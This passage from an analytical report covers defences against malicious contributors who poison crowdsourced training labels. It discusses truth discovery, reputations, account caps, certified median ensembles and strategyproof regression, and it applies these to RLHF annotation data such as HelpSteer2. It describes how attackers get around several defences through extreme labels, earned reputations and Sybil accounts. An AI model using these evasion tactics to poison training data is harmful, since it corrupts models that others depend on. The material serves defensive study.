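Fang and colleagues propose two defences. The median-of-weighted-average defence sorts the labels for each item, splits them into a few groups, takes the weighted average of each group and uses the median of those averages. The second, "maximize influence of estimation", removes the contributors whose absence would change the estimates most. It reduced the error more, but the buyer has to know that an attack is under way and how many accounts are malicious. Both defences became less effective as the malicious share grew. On a dataset of temperature forecasts with 30 per cent malicious accounts, the median defence still left a squared error of 14.57, or typically about 3.8 degrees.

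Influence is also an unreliable sign of malice. In the example with ten photographs, removing Ann changes the estimates more than removing Carl does, so a buyer who knew that one of the three contributors was malicious and judged by influence would wrongly remove Ann. The example is extreme because it has only three contributors, but the same mistake is possible whenever an honest contributor has unusual views and a dishonest one has a good record.

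### Adding past records

CRH uses only the current batch of work. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *RDPP-TD*, combine each contributor's current weight with a reputation from earlier tasks. They report up to 33.3 per cent better data quality than earlier schemes for crowd-sensing. *Can We Enhance the Quality of Mobile Crowdsensing Data Without Ground Truth?* (2024) also uses reputations, combining them with predictions to find malicious users.

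An attacker who first earns a good reputation with honest work, however, has more influence under such a scheme than under CRH.

These defences are also harder to use when the labels are opinions. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) points out that the usual quality checks do not carry over to ratings of chatbot answers, because annotators' preferences differ and no sample has a true label. A contributor may therefore receive a low weight because of a minority taste.

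### Capping what one account can do

Reliability estimation needs several labels per item, and many regression datasets have only one. A buyer can still limit each account's total weight. If an account sends n samples and n exceeds the cap c, each of its samples gets the weight c/n. In the 900-sample example, suppose all 100 false labels come from a single account. A cap of ten reduces their effect on the slope from a drop of 0.058 to a drop of 0.008, which is less than random noise typically changes it.

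The attacker can respond by making his labels more extreme. Under the same cap, using labels of 0 instead of 0.85 lowers the slope by 0.051, almost as much as before. The buyer therefore also needs the filter for extreme labels described earlier.

Das and colleagues' algorithm can find a good model even when most sources are malicious. It uses only the first n samples from each source. Its guarantee depends on honest sources supplying enough samples, but *Batch List-Decodable Linear Regression via Higher Moments* notes that individuals often supply few. It gives the example of film ratings, since one person is unlikely to rate many films.

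Another way to limit an account's influence comes from federated learning, in which contributors keep their data and send only the model updates they compute from it. A server combines these updates with a rule that resists outliers, such as a median. *On the Gradient Heterogeneity Dynamics of Adversarially Robust Federated Regression* (2026) analyses this approach for regression, assuming that fewer than half of the contributors are malicious.

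Such rules can backfire when honest contributors have different kinds of data. Suppose seven estate agents report flats that sell for 200,000 and three report houses that sell for 600,000. The true average over the agents is 320,000. If one of the seven falsely reports 600,000, the plain average rises to 360,000, an error of 40,000. The median is 200,000 with or without the attack, an error of 120,000. *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (2024) argues for the plain average when attackers can falsify only their labels and the honest contributors' data differ. An attacker who could send any number could still move the plain average arbitrarily far from the true one.

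### Certificates that count accounts

Hammoudeh and Lowd train many models on separate groups of samples, take the median of their predictions, and certify how many poisoned samples the result can withstand. A buyer can make the certificate apply to accounts instead by using only the account number to assign samples to groups. All of an account's samples then go into the same group, so one account can change only one model. A certificate of 19 therefore covers 19 accounts, however many samples each sends.

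Researchers on federated learning have built classifiers this way. *FLCert* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) divides the contributors into groups, trains a model for each group and combines the models' predictions by vote. In *Provably Secure Federated Learning against Malicious Clients*, Cao, Jia and Gong (2021) instead train each model on a random subset of contributors. With 20 of 1,000 contributors malicious, they could certify as correct 88 per cent of the answers on a standard set of handwritten digits. For regression, the median of the models' predictions replaces the vote.

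The number of accounts limits how finely a buyer can split the data. For two datasets described earlier, the table shows the largest possible certificate, which requires all the models to agree.

| Dataset | Groups | Accounts per group | Samples per model | Largest certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warfarin dosing | 59 | 1 | 79 | 29 accounts |
| Warfarin dosing | 11 | about 5 | 426 | 5 accounts |
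| HelpSteer2 | 101 | about 10 | about 210 | 50 accounts |

With 59 groups, each Warfarin model would have to fit about 200 features to data from 79 patients, so the models would rarely agree. Eleven groups are more realistic, and a certificate covering up to five research centres would still be useful in a consortium whose members know one another. For HelpSteer2, 50 accounts are more than twice the 20 that an attacker needs for a 2 per cent share. Real certificates would be smaller in every row because the models never agree completely.

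### Rules that give contributors no reason to lie

Some contributors send false labels to get a particular prediction for themselves. The fashion chain Zara used regression to forecast demand in each shop, based partly on shop managers' requests. Chen, Podimata and colleagues (2018), in *Strategyproof Linear Regression in High Dimensions*, cite evidence that many managers inflated their requests when popular items were scarce.

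A learning rule is strategyproof if no contributor can get a better result by lying, whatever the others report. Suppose three managers need 20, 40 and 60 coats, and head office sends every shop the same number. If it sends the average of their reports, the third manager can report 120 and raise the average from 40 to the 60 he wants. If it sends the median, he gains nothing by lying, because any report of 40 or more leaves the median at 40 and a lower one moves it further from 60.

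Dekel, Fischer and Procaccia extended this result to regression. They proved that minimising the sum of absolute residuals, with a suitable rule for breaking ties, is strategyproof even for groups of contributors who coordinate. A sample above the fitted line pulls it up with the same force however far above it lies, so exaggerating the label has no effect. The proof assumes that the features are public and that each contributor reports one label and wants the prediction for their own features to be close to their true label. Chen and colleagues showed that the result still holds if the buyer adds a penalty on large model weights or gives the samples different weights, provided the samples' weights don't depend on the reported labels.

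Strategyproof rules sacrifice some accuracy. The median can have almost twice the squared error of the average, for example when 51 shops need no coats and 49 need 100 each. Chen and colleagues proved that no strategyproof rule for linear regression can guarantee less than twice the squared error of least squares on truthful labels, but left open what the best possible guarantee is. Huang, Pan and colleagues (2026) show in *Tight Efficiency Guarantees for Strategyproof Linear Regression* that the best possible factor is d + 1 for a model with d values to fit. They achieve it by weighting each absolute residual by the square root of the sample's leverage. The factor is 3 for a straight line and 276 for the house-price model with 275 values, but these are worst cases, and the increase in error may be far smaller on typical data.

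Choosing the rule partly at random can bring the factor below 2 if contributors care about their average absolute error. To estimate a single number, the buyer tosses a coin to decide between using the average of the reports and using one contributor's report, picked at random. This gives a factor of 1.5. Randomness does not improve the guarantee if contributors care about their average squared error.

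People seem to respond to these incentives. Huang and colleagues cite a 2015 laboratory study in which participants misreported more under least squares than under a strategyproof rule.

None of this deters an attacker who wants the model to fail. In the coat example, the third manager has no reason to report 0, because that would lower the median from 40 to 20, but a saboteur in his place would report 0 to cause that drop. Like Huber's loss, minimising absolute residuals limits the influence of the saboteur's labels but not that of extreme features. Chen and colleagues therefore place self-interested errors between random noise and deliberate sabotage.

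The theory also fits ordinary paid labelling poorly. Someone who rates photographs for a few cents each has no stake in what the model predicts. They are tempted to save effort, and a strategyproof rule does not prevent that.

### When one person holds many accounts

All these methods treat each account as a separate person, so Sybil accounts weaken them all. Sybil accounts can shift even the median of the coat requests. If the third manager opens two more accounts and requests 60 coats from each, the five reports are 20, 40, 60, 60 and 60, and the median is 60. The proof for groups does not cover this, because it assumes every account in the group belongs to someone who wants an accurate prediction for himself.

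Wu and colleagues warn that malicious contributors can dictate the result of truth discovery if they make up more than half of all contributors. They can gain a majority on a single item with a much smaller overall share. If the marketplace picks three accounts at random for each item, an attacker with 2 per cent of the accounts holds a majority on about one item in 850, rising to about one in ten with 20 per cent of the accounts.

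A certificate that counts accounts has the same limit. *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (2024) objects that such defences tolerate only a small number of malicious contributors, while an attacker can easily inject many fake ones. This objection is strong where opening an account takes only a new e-mail address. Where accounts are expensive, the certificate sets a minimum cost for an attack. If it covers 19 accounts and each account costs the attacker $50 (an invented price), changing the certified prediction requires at least 20 accounts, which cost $1,000.

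The buyer can raise this minimum by treating linked accounts as a single account. A marketplace could tell the buyer which accounts share a bank account without naming the bank or the owner.

### What the buyer and the contributors pay

Truth discovery needs several labels for each item, which multiplies the cost of labelling. At $1 a label, labelling 10,000 items three times each costs $30,000 instead of $10,000. With $10,000, the buyer could label only 3,333 items, and a model usually learns more from new items than from repeated labels on old ones. Where only one person could observe the label, as with a blood-pressure reading at home, nobody else can provide a second one.

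These methods also depend on linking everything a person has sent, which reduces contributors' privacy. Wu and colleagues treat reputation as private information, because it can be related to someone's job, education or health. Their scheme hides both the reputations and the measurements while it calculates the result. *Enabling Reliable and Anonymous Data Collection for Fog-Assisted Mobile Crowdsensing* (2025) describes another scheme that detects malicious users while keeping contributors anonymous, and reports a modest extra computing load. Both schemes still need someone to check identities when accounts are opened, because otherwise one person could hold many anonymous accounts.

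Filtering out annotators can also exclude honest people. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) asks whether annotators should be removed for giving too many unexpected answers, and finds that chatbot developers handle such choices very differently, often without explaining why. When Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, removed the most inconsistent annotators from existing datasets, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful changed for 18.6 per cent of the prompts, and average ratings moved by more than 13 points out of 100. They argue that inconsistent answers often express no real preference, so the filtered data may be better. But an attacker whose accounts survived such a filter would also have a larger share of the remaining data.

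Honest newcomers are the most likely to be rejected by mistake, because an average over few samples is noisy. Suppose label errors have a standard deviation of 0.1 and the buyer rejects every account whose average error exceeds 0.1 in either direction. An honest contributor with ten samples has about a 1 in 640 chance of being rejected, while one with two samples has about a 1 in 6 chance. The buyer can instead accept newcomers at a low weight until they have sent more samples, which limits their influence on the model. This also gives an attacker a reason to open accounts early.
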